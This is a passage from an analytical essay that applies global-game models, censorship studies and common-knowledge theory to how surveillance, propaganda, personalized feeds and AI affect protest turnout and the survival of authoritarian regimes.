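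But crowds can also attract people. Another German experiment recruited supporters and opponents of the far-right party Alternative für Deutschland before its marches in Berlin in 2018 and Erfurt in 2019, and showed each person either a high or a low expert forecast of turnout for their own side. Compared with those shown the low forecast, right-wing supporters shown the high one were 6.1 percentage points less likely to say they would go, while left-wing counter-protesters were 5.8 points more likely. The left-wing participants knew more people who had protested before and were more likely to think protests were fun, and the counter-protests had music. Lichbach's community solutions would lead us to expect this result, since a crowd of friends is worth joining for its own sake. The experiment mostly measured intentions, though, because few people sent in the photographs that would have proved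 they went.

How much surveillance reduces turnout depends heavily on whether people step in or stay home when others drop out. If fear alone would cut turnout by 10 percentage points, and people respond to one another as they did in Hong Kong, the final drop is 10/1.55, or about 6.5 points, because some people step in to replace those who drop out. If the response were equally strong in the other direction, the drop would be 10/0.45, or about 22 points. These figures are only a rough guide, since Cantoni and colleagues warn against taking their estimate too literally.

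Shadmehr offers a way to reconcile the Hong Kong result with older theories in which crowds attract people, based on how many people a movement needs. If a goal takes one supporter in ten and people already expect two in ten to come, those who hear that the crowd will be larger can conclude that they aren't needed. If the goal takes six in ten, the same news makes success seem more likely and each additional marcher more useful. The 2016 march had modest aims. Its organizers wanted to denounce the city's chief executive and rally support for democratic parties before an election. When the aim is to topple a regime, Shadmehr expects participation to become a strategic complement, meaning that people are more willing to join when they expect others to.

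The same model implies that, within a certain range, a surveillance state can be more likely to fall if overthrowing it takes more people, because fewer of its opponents assume that others will do it. This holds only if people mainly care about whether their own participation would be decisive, and surveillance also makes it riskier for them to find out.

These experiments are weak evidence of how people would behave in an uprising. Participants faced a far smaller risk than Iranians did in January 2026, and the researchers changed what people knew about turnout without changing their chance of punishment. The Hong Kong students also thought that a larger march was more likely to provoke a violent crackdown, which gave them a reason to stay away from a large march. Cantoni and colleagues note that this reason disappears where all protest is illegal and a crackdown is almost certain anyway.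 There, a larger crowd can only make each person safer, so they expect it to attract people. If they and Shadmehr are right, the feedback that limits how much surveillance reduces turnout at a tolerated march would make surveillance reduce turnout even more in a revolt.

### When repression brings more people out

Harsh repression can also backfire. When the police beat or shoot protesters, they make taking part more dangerous, but they may also make it feel more necessary. If anger raised the value the nurse places on marching from 600 to 5,000, she would march even with a 60 percent chance of being identified.

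Police crackdowns seem to have strengthened protests in several cases. In Hong Kong in 2014, according to Cantoni and colleagues, a crackdown helped set off the Umbrella Revolution, which lasted until December and was even larger than that year's July march. In Leipzig, the crowd grew sharply in the week after the violent police operation of 2 October 1989. Nepal's prime minister resigned the day after police killed 19 people.

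These cases can't show how often repression backfires, because people remember the crackdowns that failed and seldom hear of the protests that a few early arrests prevented. All three movements were also already growing. Apolte notes that a government can in principle stop an uprising by making it dangerous enough to take part, but that it may be unable or unwilling to use the necessary force. In January 2026 the Iranian government was both able and willing, and it regained control of the streets, at least for a time.

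Anger also needs organization to become an uprising. Peasants in two Vietnamese provinces rebelled in 1930 and 1931, during a famine. A worse famine in the same area around the turn of the century had killed thirty thousand people without causing widespread protest. Popkin attributed the difference to organization, since by 1930 more than three hundred Communists were working there. If a ruler has already used surveillance to break up the groups that could organize protests, he or she may be able to survive a great deal of anger.

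Surveillance may also let a ruler punish protesters while causing less anger. A shooting in a public square gives thousands of people the same grievance at once, and there is usually a video. If the police instead identify the marchers and have them dismissed from their jobs one at a time over the following year, there is no single event to protest, and outsiders may not connect the cases.

But punishment deters only those who know about it, and a ruler who publicizes it gives people a reason to be angry. Texting protesters partly avoids this problem, because the recipients will probably warn their friends but bystanders have nothing to film.

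## How rulers can change the outcome by manipulating information

If the text messages that Iran's authorities sent to protesters kept people at home, they did so by changing what people believed rather than physically stopping them. Economists study this kind of influence with a simple game in which a population decides whether to attack a regime. In later versions, the ruler can manipulate what people know.

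### The regime-change game

Everyone in a large population decides at the same moment whether to attack. The regime has strength θ and falls if the share of people attacking reaches θ. Attacking lowers a person's payoff by t (unrelated to the t for tactics in Little's model) and raises it by 1 if the regime falls. An attacker therefore gets 1 − t if the regime falls and −t if it survives, while someone who stays home gets 0. Attacking is worthwhile only if the regime's chance of falling is at least t.

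In *Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change*, Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan (2007) first suppose that everyone in this game knows θ, the regime's strength. A regime with a strength of 0 or less falls even if nobody attacks, and one with a strength above 1 survives even if everybody does. In between, there are two equilibria. Everyone attacks in one, because the regime will then fall, and nobody attacks in the other, because a lone attacker would fail and lose t. Knowing the regime's exact strength in this range doesn't help anyone predict which equilibrium will occur.

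Now suppose nobody knows θ exactly. Each person sees only a private signal, which is θ plus a small random error. Economists call this a global game, and Morris and Shin (2000) explain in *Global Games* that such games often have only one equilibrium. Someone whose signal is far below 0 is sure the regime will fall, and attacks whatever the others do. Someone with a slightly higher signal knows that many others probably have signals that low, and so attacks too. The same reasoning works downwards from people whose signals are so high that they would never attack. The two lines of reasoning meet at a single cut-off, x*, and people attack only if their signal is below it.

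The regime falls if its strength is at or below a threshold θ*, which two conditions determine. First, a regime of strength θ* only just falls, so the share of people attacking it must be exactly θ*, while the rest stay at home. Second, a person whose signal is exactly x* is indifferent between attacking and staying at home, so she must think the regime will fall with probability t.

If she had no earlier opinion about θ, her chance can be worked out from the errors alone. The regime is weaker than θ* if her error is larger than x* − θ*. At strength θ*, the people with errors larger than that are the ones who stay at home, and their share is 1 − θ*. Her chance is therefore 1 − θ*, which gives

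1 − θ* = t, or θ* = 1 − t

If the cost of attacking, t, is 0.3, every regime with a strength below 0.7 falls. If the ruler raises t to 0.6, regimes with a strength between 0.4 and 0.7 survive, and only weaker ones fall. When the errors are tiny, almost everyone attacks a regime of strength 0.5 at the lower cost, and almost nobody does at the higher cost. Yet even at the higher cost, each person would gain 0.4 if everyone attacked.

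Some people will attack however much they stand to lose. *Public Communication in Regime Change games* (Lukyanov and Makhmudova, 2025) includes a share α of these partisans in its model, which raises the threshold to α + (1 − α)(1 − t). If a tenth of the population are partisans, the threshold rises from 0.70 to 0.73 when t is 0.3, but from 0.40 to 0.46 when t is 0.6. Partisans therefore make more difference when other people have more to lose by protesting (a higher t), provided they know how many partisans there are.

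AI could raise both t and θ. Surveillance that identifies more protesters raises t. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) cites an OpenAI report on banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to debug a tool for monitoring social media. The users had also drafted promotional material explaining how the tool's results could go to Chinese embassies and to agents watching protests abroad. Automated policing could raise θ by letting fewer loyal officers hold off a larger crowd. But a ruler who visibly raises the cost of protest may also suggest that he fears collapse. *The Welfare Effects of Policy Signalling in a Regime Change Game* (2025) examines this possibility.

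The game leaves out Olson's free-rider problem, since someone who stays at home gets nothing from the regime's fall. The payoff of 1 must therefore be a private reward of the kind Tullock described. The formula makes revolt look too easy when people only want a better government.

### Why public signals are dangerous

Everyone sees a public signal, such as an election result or a turnout figure on national television, and knows that everyone else sees it too. If the signal is precise enough, people's estimates of θ become nearly identical, and everyone knows they are. The situation is then close to the original game, in which everyone knew θ and there were two equilibria. *A Global Game with Heterogenous Priors* (2013) credits this result to Morris and Shin, Hellwig and Metz, who showed that the outcome depends on how precise the public signal is relative to the private ones.

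Precision here means 1 divided by the variance of the errors. If the errors follow a normal distribution, several equilibria can return once

precision of the public signal > 2.5 × √(precision of the private signals)

Suppose people's private errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, which is a precision of 100. A public signal then makes the outcome unpredictable if its precision is above 25, which is a standard deviation below 0.2. Its errors can therefore be almost twice as large as people's private errors and still have this effect.

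If both kinds of signal have a standard deviation of 0.1, t is 0.5 and the public signal puts the regime's strength at 0.5, the equations have three solutions for θ*: one barely above 0, one at 0.5 and one barely below 1. Almost any regime might survive, or almost any might fall, depending on what people expect of one another.

People can also learn by watching what others do. In the model of *Observing Actions in Global Games* (2021), each person receives a private signal about how many others are acting. The signal reveals something about the regime's strength, which should favour a single equilibrium, but it also helps people coordinate. The effect on coordination is stronger, so several equilibria return once the signals are precise enough. A video of a packed square, or the announced total in a system of conditional pledges, could therefore make an uprising possible again after fear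 had ruled it out.

Public information has less effect on people who openly disagree. *A Global Game with Heterogenous Priors* shows that there is again only one equilibrium if people start with very different opinions about the regime's strength and know that they do. A ruler who could maintain such disagreements might not need to hide every piece of bad news.

It is hard to know how much of this applies outside the model. In their lecture slides *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games* (2007), Morris and Shin themselves raise the problem that nobody knows what these noisy signals are in real life. The distinction between public and private information also matters less in experiments than in the theory. *Global Games with Noisy Information Sharing* (2015) cites a laboratory test by Frank Heinemann, Rosemarie Nagel and Peter Ockenfels that found "only small differences in behavior" between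 groups with common information and groups with private information. In both kinds of group, people mostly followed cut-off rules, and changes in the payoffs moved the cut-offs in the direction the theory predicts.

The evidence therefore better supports the prediction that a higher t deters attacks than the prediction that a public signal makes the outcome unpredictable. But this evidence comes from laboratory experiments, in which participants risk a few euros and no ruler tries to mislead them.

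### What China's censors removed

The best-known evidence about what information rulers fear comes from China in the early 2010s. For a study published in 2013, Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts downloaded posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media services before the censors could reach them, and checked which ones disappeared. The censors often left up harsh criticism of the government. They concentrated on removing posts about events that might bring people onto the streets, including posts that supported the government.

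In 2014 the same researchers tested this with an experiment. They wrote posts, submitted them to many Chinese sites at random and watched which ones the censors blocked. They also set up their own social media site and obtained censorship software from Chinese firms, whose support staff explained how to use it. The results again showed that the censors mainly targeted collective action.

The regime-change game roughly implies that a ruler should tolerate complaints but suppress news of a gathering crowd. People who read complaints learn that others are unhappy, but not that others are about to act. People who hear about a gathering crowd learn what others are doing, which is the kind of information that restores multiple equilibria.

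Later work makes the pattern less clear. Dimitar Gueorguiev and Edmund Malesky argued in 2019 that some of the criticism survived because the government had asked for public comments on its policies. Qin, Strömberg and Wu found that protests and strikes spread from city to city through Weibo in the same period, so the censors can't have removed everything that mattered. The private joke about immortality that WeChat blocked in 2025 had nothing to do with organizing. When software reads the posts, a government no longer has to save its censors for the most dangerous ones, so the main reason left to tolerate criticism is that rulers learn from it.

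### What a failed uprising teaches

When a regime survives an uprising, everyone learns that it is stronger than the threshold. If t is 0.6, for example, they learn that θ is above 0.4. Angeletos and colleagues extend the game to many rounds. After the first failed attack, everyone knows that the regime is too strong to fall by itself. There is then always an equilibrium in which nobody attacks again, and if people learn nothing new, it is the only one.

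After a regime survives an attack, new private information can make another attack possible because people give less weight to that survival as a sign of strength. This works best if people initially thought the regime was strong, since they also rely less on that initial view. A more aggressive failed attack makes the regime look stronger, so people need more new information before they can attack again.

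The model predicts quiet periods in which an uprising is impossible, and tense periods in which one is possible but may not happen. A small piece of news can turn a quiet period into a tense one, or the reverse. The regime's strength may determine whether it eventually falls, but not when it falls or how many attempts that takes. A ruler who crushes an early protest can gain a quiet period without arresting everyone who might join the next protest.

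Surviving a revolt is less reassuring for a regime if its strength can change without anyone noticing. A regime that was strong in January may be weak by November, so people may try again even after a crushing defeat. Iran's protests in November 2026 fit this version of the model, since the war had given people good reason to think the regime had weakened, but they would also fit many other explanations.

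### Hidden propaganda

A ruler can also alter the private signals themselves. In Edmond's (2013) *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change*, the regime knows its own strength and can spend resources to inflate every citizen's signal of it. Citizens know that rulers do this, but they can't see how much their own signals have been inflated. Someone with a signal of 0.6 may be living under a strong regime or under a weaker one that has inflated the signal. Because citizens can't tell which, they can't simply subtract the propaganda, and it can work even on people who know it exists.

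Edmond finds a single equilibrium, in which the regime gets harder to overthrow if the number of signals stays the same but each becomes precise enough. In a simplified example, a regime's strength is 0.45, people attack if their signal is below 0.50, and propaganda adds 0.06 to everyone's signal. Precise signals would then cluster around 0.51, so most people would not attack.

| Standard deviation of errors | Share attacking without propaganda | Share attacking with propaganda | Does propaganda save the regime? |
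|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 60% | 48% | No |
| 0.02 | 99% | 31% | Yes |

A small lie moves most people's signals past the cut-off when errors are small, because the signals are close together, but only a few when errors are large and the signals are widely scattered. This example keeps the cut-off fixed, whereas the citizens in Edmond's model would adjust it because they expect some propaganda.

Edmond finds that having more sources of information usually makes a regime easier to overthrow. Each additional newspaper or website improves what citizens know, although it also gives the ruler another source to slant. The exception is when there are strong economies of scale in controlling information, meaning that slanting many sources takes little more effort than slanting one. If every newsroom needs its own censor, a hundred newspapers require about a hundred times as many censors as one. But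 if all hundred reach their readers through one platform, the ruler may be able to slant what those readers see with a single change to its ranking software.

AI could create economies of scale in manipulating information. A ruler who controls one language model could slant the answers in every app built on it. Waight and colleagues found that state media already influence even models the government doesn't control. But AI can also add sources the ruler doesn't control, such as a foreign chatbot or a model that runs on someone's own laptop. The ruler then has to block these sources or accept that citizens can use them to check what he tells them.

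In Edmond's model, the most useful information source for a ruler would be a highly accurate AI assistant that everyone consults and that he can slightly distort without anyone noticing. But if people knew that everyone else was getting the same answer, that answer would work as a public signal and might help them coordinate.

A ruler also has to know how strong he is before he can decide how much to lie. Edmond assumes that rulers know this, but the Shah of Iran didn't. AI might help rulers judge their strength. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* notes that Iranian agencies have already used software that measures sentiment in text to estimate public attitudes.

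### Propaganda from both sides

Edmond's model has no opposition leader to answer the propaganda. Lukyanov and Makhmudova add one, so that each citizen's signal becomes

θ + y − z + error

where y is the regime's propaganda and z is the opposition's. Both sides know the regime's true strength, and lying costs each of them more the further they go. Their citizens, unlike Edmond's, take the signal at face value and don't allow for either side's lies.

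Neither side spends anything on propaganda if the regime is very weak or very strong, because lying wouldn't change the outcome. When the regime is on the brink of collapse, only the opposition uses propaganda. It uses more when victory is worth more to it relative to the cost of lying, and when citizens' signals are more precise. It uses less when citizens have more to lose by attacking. Surveillance could therefore reduce an opposition's propaganda as well as deter its supporters, because there is less point in encouraging people who are too frightened to act.

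The finding that a failing regime stays silent depends on the payoffs Lukyanov and Makhmudova assume for the ruler. He gains θ minus the size of the attack if he holds on, and nothing if he leaves. At the tipping point these are equal, so he is indifferent to losing power and has no reason to pay for propaganda. A dictator who expects prison or death if he loses power has a strong interest in keeping it, so he may still pay for propaganda at that point. Iran's government, for example, did not fall silent in January 2026.

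If lying became easier, both sides in this model would benefit, but near the tipping point the opposition would benefit more because the regime uses no propaganda there. If rulers close to losing power do use propaganda in practice, that advantage could disappear. The assumption that citizens believe what they read also becomes harder to defend as they learn how easily AI can produce propaganda.

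### Repression that the public doesn't see

Rulers can hide their actions as well as what kind of rulers they are. During Brazil's military dictatorship, the regime told its torturers to "press hard without leaving marks". Governments also charge dissidents with invented non-political crimes, even when they could charge them with real political ones.

*Revealed and Concealed Repression* (Titova, Canen and colleagues, 2025) explains why a regime can benefit from hiding its repression. In its model, activists first decide whether to organize. If they do, the regime can give in, repress them openly, or repress them secretly at an extra cost. The public then decides whether to protest, and a protest succeeds only if there are organized activists to lead it. The public learns from open repression that these activists exist, but when repression is secret, people can't tell whether there is a movement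 to join.

Publicizing a punishment deters people but may also anger them. A ruler can avoid this problem by punishing activists quietly, because other activists will usually hear about it and the wider public doesn't need to know. Surveillance software could make secrecy easier, because the police can wait and charge marchers later with something unrelated.

When repression becomes easier to hide, a regime hides more of it and also has more reason to repress. Total repression can therefore rise while visible repression falls, which makes the government look more tolerant. Titova and colleagues found some support for this in the Brazilian truth commission's final report, where open and hidden repression were negatively correlated.

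They also estimated monthly repression in Russia from 2020 to 2025, using observed cases and opinion surveys about activists. Visible repression rose over the period, much as Freedom House and Varieties of Democracy, two organizations that rate political freedom, report. But estimated total repression was close to its maximum throughout. This suggests that Russia was already highly repressive before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, but hid more of its repression then.

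The hidden part of that estimate is inferred from the model's assumptions about how the regime and the public respond to each other, and from surveys in a country where people have reason to hide their opinions. The Brazilian evidence is more direct, because the commission investigated after the dictatorship had ended.

If Titova and colleagues are right, some of the evidence on AI and repression should be treated with more caution. The link that Frantz and colleagues found between digital repression and torture, for example, relies on what outside experts can learn. A government that used AI to hide its repression might appear to have stopped. Conversely, if researchers improve at uncovering abuses faster than governments improve at hiding them, visible repression can rise while total repression falls.

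### When people know the same things

Censorship also affects how similar people's information is. If everyone reads the same newspaper, each reader can guess what the others know. This helps people act together, but it may also convince them that enough others will act without them. *Similarity of Information and Collective Action* (Basak, Deb and Kuvalekar, 2024) models this temptation to free ride, which the basic regime-change game lacks.

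In a version of the paper's introductory example, two unions decide whether to strike against a new law. Each may receive a warning that the law is harmful, and considers striking only if it receives one. Stopping a harmful law is worth 1 to each union, and striking costs 0.5. If both strike, they are certain to stop the law. If only one strikes, it succeeds with probability q.

Suppose a union has received the warning and thinks there is a chance p that the other has too. If the other union strikes, joining it raises the chance of success from q to 1. If the other doesn't, striking alone raises the chance from 0 to q. A strike is therefore worth

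p × (1 − q) + (1 − p) × q

and the union should strike if this is at least 0.5.

| Chance that the other union also got the warning | Value of striking if one strike rarely works (q = 0.2) | Value of striking if one strike usually works (q = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.38, so it stays at work | 0.62, so it strikes |
| 80% | 0.68, so it strikes | 0.32, so it stays at work |

Sharing the same information gives each union the confidence to act when one strike rarely works, but a reason to leave striking to the other when one strike is usually enough.

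Basak and colleagues show that the same holds in a larger model of regime change. More similar information increases the largest turnout possible in equilibrium against resilient regimes, which fall only if many people take part, but can reduce it against weak regimes. They suggest this could explain why a shared social network increased protest in Russia, while news of others' plans kept some students at home in Hong Kong.

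If everyone has the same information, it becomes more likely that everyone acts but also that no one does, so a larger possible turnout doesn't guarantee success.

The effect also depends on what "similar" means. *Similarity of Information in Games* (2026), by the same economists, gives an example in which depositors' signals about a bank become more correlated, yet the largest possible run on the bank gets smaller. A depositor with middling news runs only if others probably have middling or bad news too, but signals can become more correlated overall and still lead that depositor to expect others to have good news. The paper therefore uses a stricter definition, under which information is more similar if, whatever signal a person gets, other people are more likely to have received exactly the same one.

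A popular chatbot would make people's information more similar if it gave everyone the same answer about last night's protest, and less similar if it adapted its answer to each user. Personalized feeds may reduce the similarity further. *Crisis without Collapse* (Ova 2026) treats them as purely private signals, under which people revolt only in extreme conditions.

If restricting the press makes people's information less similar, as Basak and colleagues argue, the strongest authoritarian governments have the most to gain from doing it. A weaker government that restricts the press may face larger protests, because people can no longer count on others to protest for them. Free media can also help a ruler by showing him what people are angry about, which this model leaves out. *Conflict, Information, and Regime-Change*, published by the Italian society for public economics (SIEP), finds that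 whether free media helps a ruler overall depends on the regime's strength and on whether it can respond with policies that reduce the discontent. A ruler who uses AI to find out what people want but cannot provide it would gain little from knowing it.

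## Whether personalized feeds destroy common knowledge

Two people can read the same news without either knowing that the other has read it. If each will protest only if the other does, both may stay at home. A medium can therefore help people act together by showing them who else has seen the news, as well as by telling them what has happened. Personalized feeds may hide who else has seen it, which could protect a government without any censorship.

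### Knowing that others know

In *Rational Ritual*, Chwe (2001) argues that people who want to act only if others join them need common knowledge of the plan. Public squares, ceremonies and broadcasts supply it in a way that private messages don't, because people in the audience know that others are watching too.

In 1977 Egypt's president, Anwar el-Sadat, tried to raise the price of bread, and major riots followed. The government later made the loaves gradually smaller and quietly replaced some of the wheat flour with cheaper corn flour. A price rise is public, but people who noticed that their loaf had shrunk couldn't tell how many others had noticed.

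People who all know the same thing may still fail to act together if they don't know that the others know it. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla want to protest outside a ministry on a night when the guards are away, but each will go only if sure that the other two will come. A friend who works there texts each of them separately that the guards will be away tonight. All three now know, but none of them can tell whether the others got the text, so they all stay at home.

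Suppose the friend then tells each of them, again separately, that the other two got the text. Everyone now knows that everyone knows. But Ana doesn't know that Ben has heard about her text. For all she knows, he is still wondering whether anyone else knows and will stay at home, so she stays at home too. Another round of private messages would only move the doubt one step further. If the friend instead tells all three together, they can go. Chwe compares this to copying people into an email openly rather than blind. Only an open copy shows each person who else received the message.

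Rulers also need common knowledge. Chwe treats obedience as a coordination problem, because people are more willing to support an authority when others do. On this view, a royal procession worked partly because each onlooker could see that others were watching too. Such gatherings could also turn against the ruler. Crowds at public executions, which were meant to display the state's power, sometimes rescued the condemned.

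*Elevating Common Knowledge* (Chwe 2015) describes a small test of the idea by Eric Arias in a rural community in Oaxaca, Mexico. An audio soap opera against domestic violence had an effect when people heard it over the village loudspeaker or in community meetings, but it did not significantly change the attitudes of people who heard it on a CD player at home. This is good evidence that publicity matters for social norms, but the villagers did not risk prison by changing their attitudes, as people who oppose a ruler might.

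### Why more confirmations may not help

In 1989 the economist Ariel Rubinstein used a game to show that no finite exchange of private confirmations can create the common knowledge that a public event does. In a version of the game, the leaders of a miners' union and a dockers' union can bring down a weak government if they both strike. The government is equally likely to be weak or strong. A leader who strikes gains 1 if the strike succeeds and loses 2 if it fails, while one who doesn't strike gets 0, so each needs to be at least two-thirds sure of success to strike.

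Only the miners' leader can find out whether the government is weak. If it is, her computer emails the dockers' leader, his computer confirms automatically, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on until an email gets lost. Each email has a 1 percent chance of getting lost.

If the dockers' leader receives nothing, the government is almost certainly strong, so he doesn't strike. If the miners' leader has sent one email and heard nothing back, either her email or his reply went missing. The probability that it was her email is 50.25 percent, slightly more than half, because his reply could go missing only if hers had arrived. He won't strike if he never got her email, so she is less than half sure that he will, and she doesn't strike either.

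If the dockers' leader received her email, replied and heard nothing more, he reasons in the same way that his reply probably got lost. In that case she won't strike, so he doesn't either. The argument works for any number of confirmations, so even after a thousand, neither leader strikes, although both know that the government is weak and a joint strike would succeed.

Real people would probably be bolder. Rubinstein found it hard to believe that someone who saw 17 messages on the screen would hold back. *contra common knowledge*, a post on the Alignment Forum, goes further, arguing that common knowledge never occurs in the real world and matters less than people usually think.

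A weaker condition is more realistic. In *Prosocial Media*, Weyl, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) call literal common knowledge an absurdly strict requirement and use a probabilistic version. Everyone must think a fact likely, think it likely that everyone else thinks so, and so on. The crowd in a packed square can meet this condition even if a few people aren't paying attention. The union leaders can't meet it by email, because whichever leader is waiting for a reply always thinks it slightly more likely than not that the other didn't get the last email.

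### Close friends and obvious places

Private conversations can create common knowledge within a small group if its members all talk to one another. Chwe imagines four people who will each act if at least three of them do. If they form a square and each talks only to two neighbours, everyone learns that three people are willing. But nobody knows whether the fourth person, whom both their neighbours talk to, is willing, so nobody can count on their neighbours to act, and nobody does. If three of them instead all talk to one another and the fourth talks to only one of them, the network still has four links, but those three will act.

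The sociologist Doug McAdam studied volunteers for the 1964 Freedom Summer, a civil rights campaign in Mississippi. People with a strong tie to another potential participant were much more likely to take part, while weak ties made no difference. This may be because close friends are more likely to know what each other's friends think, even though acquaintances spread news further.

A mass movement can form without common knowledge among all its members. *Communication and Coordination in Social Networks* (Chwe, 2000) shows that the smallest networks that allow coordination sort people into stages, from initial adopters to late adopters. People need common knowledge only within their own stage, as long as they also know about the earlier stages. A group chat of fifty friends could therefore start a protest that thousands join, provided the thousands find out about it.

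People can sometimes coordinate without any message. In an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, two people lose each other in a department store. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* analyses this example as a game. If there are four places to wait and each person picks one at random, they will meet one time in four. But if one place is obvious, each may go there because each expects the other to find it obvious too. Schelling called such a choice a focal point.

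A capital's main square or the anniversary of a massacre can be a focal point for protest, as Monday evenings at St Nicholas Church were in Leipzig. Focal points let people gather without sending messages that the police could intercept, although the police can guess the place as easily as anyone else. Personalized feeds may leave people with fewer new focal points, because a slogan or a date works only if people expect others to recognize it, but the feeds are less likely to erase old ones.

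### The argument from personalized feeds

Ova, an independent researcher, argues that personalized feeds have dismantled the sources of common knowledge that past revolutions relied on. People learned about the public mood through city squares, single-channel television and the Friday prayer networks of Iran in 1978 and 1979, and they could see that others were learning it too. Because an algorithm selects each user's feed individually, everyone may be angry about the same thing without knowing that everyone else is.

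Ova says that with personalized feeds, "a million people can hold the same grievance separately, forever". No ruler has to plan this, since people choose the feeds because they like them.

Ova's model assumes that personalized media provide no public signal of how discontented people are, and the conclusion follows almost directly from that assumption. The paper defends the assumption against several objections and concedes that the effect could in theory go either way.

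One objection is that social media increased protest in Russia, and mobile phones did so in Africa during downturns. Ova replies that those studies measured the effect of connecting people, which makes it easier to learn that others are acting. Curating what each person sees instead replaces content that everyone saw with content that only one person may have seen. Both effects could be real, and the studies can't show which is now larger, since they cover years before today's feeds. In 2015, the year before Twitter introduced algorithmic ranking, Chwe described Facebook and Twitter as prime generators of common knowledge.

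Another objection is that turnout is a public signal, as it was in Leipzig. Ova accepts this and adds that feeds make individual acts of protest more visible, but they hide how many people are seeing the same thing. Market prices are also public signals, and a crash can bring people out to protest, but Ova argues that governments now respond to crashes faster than crowds do.

Ova also looks at the protests of 2019 to 2024 in Hong Kong, Chile, Lebanon, Iraq, Sri Lanka and Bangladesh. The theory predicts that a mass uprising will succeed only if living standards have recently fallen sharply, people have a public signal, and the government can't buy off the discontented. Only Sri Lanka and Bangladesh changed regimes, and Ova judges that neither government had money to offer. But this is a weak test of the claim about feeds, because Ova counts crowds in squares as a temporary public signal. Nearly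 every mass uprising fills squares, so a successful one could hardly count against the theory. All six also drew big crowds when personalized feeds were already common.

A ruler who openly interferes with a platform may create the public signal that personalized feeds lack. When Nepal blocked social media in 2025, people lost the same apps at the same time and knew that others had lost them too. A change in what each person's feed showed would have been much harder to rally against.

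### How much people still see in common

The most direct evidence on overlap comes from engineers who wanted to deliver videos more cheaply. In *SILC*, Masood, Kannan and colleagues (2026) collected viewing records from 100 TikTok users around the world. Over six months, only 23 percent of the videos in the data had more than one viewer among these users. When two users watched the same video, they watched it within 24 hours of each other about half the time.

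This is weak evidence of extreme fragmentation, because a mass audience is hard to detect in a small sample. Suppose 1 percent of a country of 50 million people watch a video of police beating someone. The video has half a million viewers, but the chance that at least two of 100 randomly chosen citizens have seen it is only about 26 percent. The TikTok users also lived in different countries, so they probably had less in common than neighbours would.

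Attention on these platforms is very concentrated. In the TikTok data, about 20 percent of videos received 80 percent of the views. *Shorter Is Different* (2024) compares two Chinese platforms, Kuaishou, which specializes in short videos, and Bilibili, which has longer ones. The most popular 0.1 percent of videos received 58.8 percent of all views on Kuaishou and 28.9 percent on Bilibili. More than a third of Kuaishou's videos had ten views or fewer, but about 7,000 had more than five million. Short-video feeds can produce huge audiences even in China, where the government fears such audiences.

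Studies of news also find less fragmentation than Ova's argument might suggest. *Polarization of news diets over time* (Kmetty, Stefkovics and colleagues, 2026) analysed five years of Google browsing history from 618 Hungarians. Political segregation in their news reading stayed fairly stable over the five years. But news was a small part of what they did online, and the browsing history doesn't show what they saw in their social media feeds.

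Overlap may also shrink in election years, just when people need it. Kmetty and colleagues cite an American study in which the overlap between Democrats' and Republicans' media diets fell from 65 percent in 2015 to 50 percent in 2016, an election year. Broadcast television still gives Americans a fairly common view of events, according to *Our Shared Reality*, but its audience is shrinking as people, especially the young, stop following the news.

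People who use the same outlets can still see different stories. *Ideological Asymmetries, but no Fragmentation* (2026) maps the news that German Twitter users shared in March 2023 and finds no strong fragmentation overall. But for some outlets popular on the right, users hostile to elites and the EU shared different stories from those shared by users with the opposite views.

*Modest Algorithmic Mediation can Maximize Topical Diversity in Hybrid Human-AI Systems* (2026) finds that a modest amount of algorithmic ranking widens the range of topics each user shares, while strong ranking narrows it. But a person with wide interests and a varied feed may still have seen nothing that their neighbours saw.

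Together, these studies make it hard to believe that feeds have abolished mass audiences. But they measure only what people see, and Ova's argument depends on what people know about one another.

### Whether people can tell what others have seen

A personalized feed doesn't show users how many other people have seen the same post, but a view count partly fills that gap. Someone who sees that four million people have watched a video of a protest knows that the news has spread and that the other viewers can see the number too. But they can't tell from the count whether those viewers live in the same city or approved of what they saw.

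Likes are also an imperfect guide to what people have seen. The title of a study by Barrie, Atalay and ElKattan (2026), *Information Diets Are More Diverse in Attention Than in Engagement*, states its main result. If people look at a wider range of posts than they like or share, their likes and shares will understate how much they have seen in common. The gap is probably larger in a dictatorship, because liking the wrong post can be dangerous.

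Visible counts also give power to whoever runs the platform. *Platform-Induced Coordination* (Chitiva and Hernández, 2026) models users who each see some posts and how many other people see each one. Users want to act according to their own leanings and the general mood, but also to stay close to what others do. Each post gives them some information about the mood and about its author. The more people see a post, the more weight each reader gives it, because each expects the other readers to respond to it too.

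The platform can therefore raise participation by spreading posts from people inclined to act, and lower it by spreading posts from people who are not. It doesn't have to delete or alter any posts. A ruler who controlled the feed could use this to make a restless country look calm. But the model assumes that users don't ask why the platform is showing them these posts. People who distrust the feed might discount what it shows them.

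Weyl and colleagues worry about the opposite mistake, that people may take the view of a narrow group for a national consensus because feeds rarely show which community is seeing and agreeing with a post. They propose labels that would show where a post has wide support and where it divides people, but they don't measure how often people make this mistake. If people often overestimate agreement, feeds could sometimes make challengers too bold, and a small group might march because it expects the whole city to join.

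People also misjudged one another long before personalized feeds. In a 1972 survey that Chwe cites, 15 percent of white Americans favoured racial segregation, but 72 percent believed that most white people in their area did. Nearly everyone watched the same few television channels at the time, but people learn each other's views from a shared medium only if somebody expresses them there.

There is little direct evidence yet on whether AI assistants are focusing people's attention on the same things again. Even if an assistant gives everyone the same summary of a protest, each person reads it alone. Chwe describes how New York's Metropolitan Opera decided in 1995 to show translations on a small screen at each seat, which the viewer could switch off. Even if everyone in the audience was reading the same words, nobody could be sure that the others were. An AI summary has the same limitation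 unless the assistant also shows how many people have asked about the protest.

Losing a common medium probably hurts challengers more than rulers. Ministers and generals still attend the same meetings and read the same briefings. Weyl and colleagues find a parallel in Neal Stephenson's novel *The Diamond Age*, in which the poor get personalized news while the powerful all read one newspaper. A government can also send an emergency alert to every phone in the country, which its opponents can't do. But rulers lose too, because a parade or speech impresses people less when they doubt that others are watching.

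### Keeping opinion divided on purpose

Rulers might also use AI to divide the public deliberately. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models an elite that needs majority support for its policies but can pay to change people's minds. The elite chooses between two policies, and its preference can change unpredictably from one period to the next. Polarization here means that the public is evenly split between the two policies, not that the two sides hate each other.

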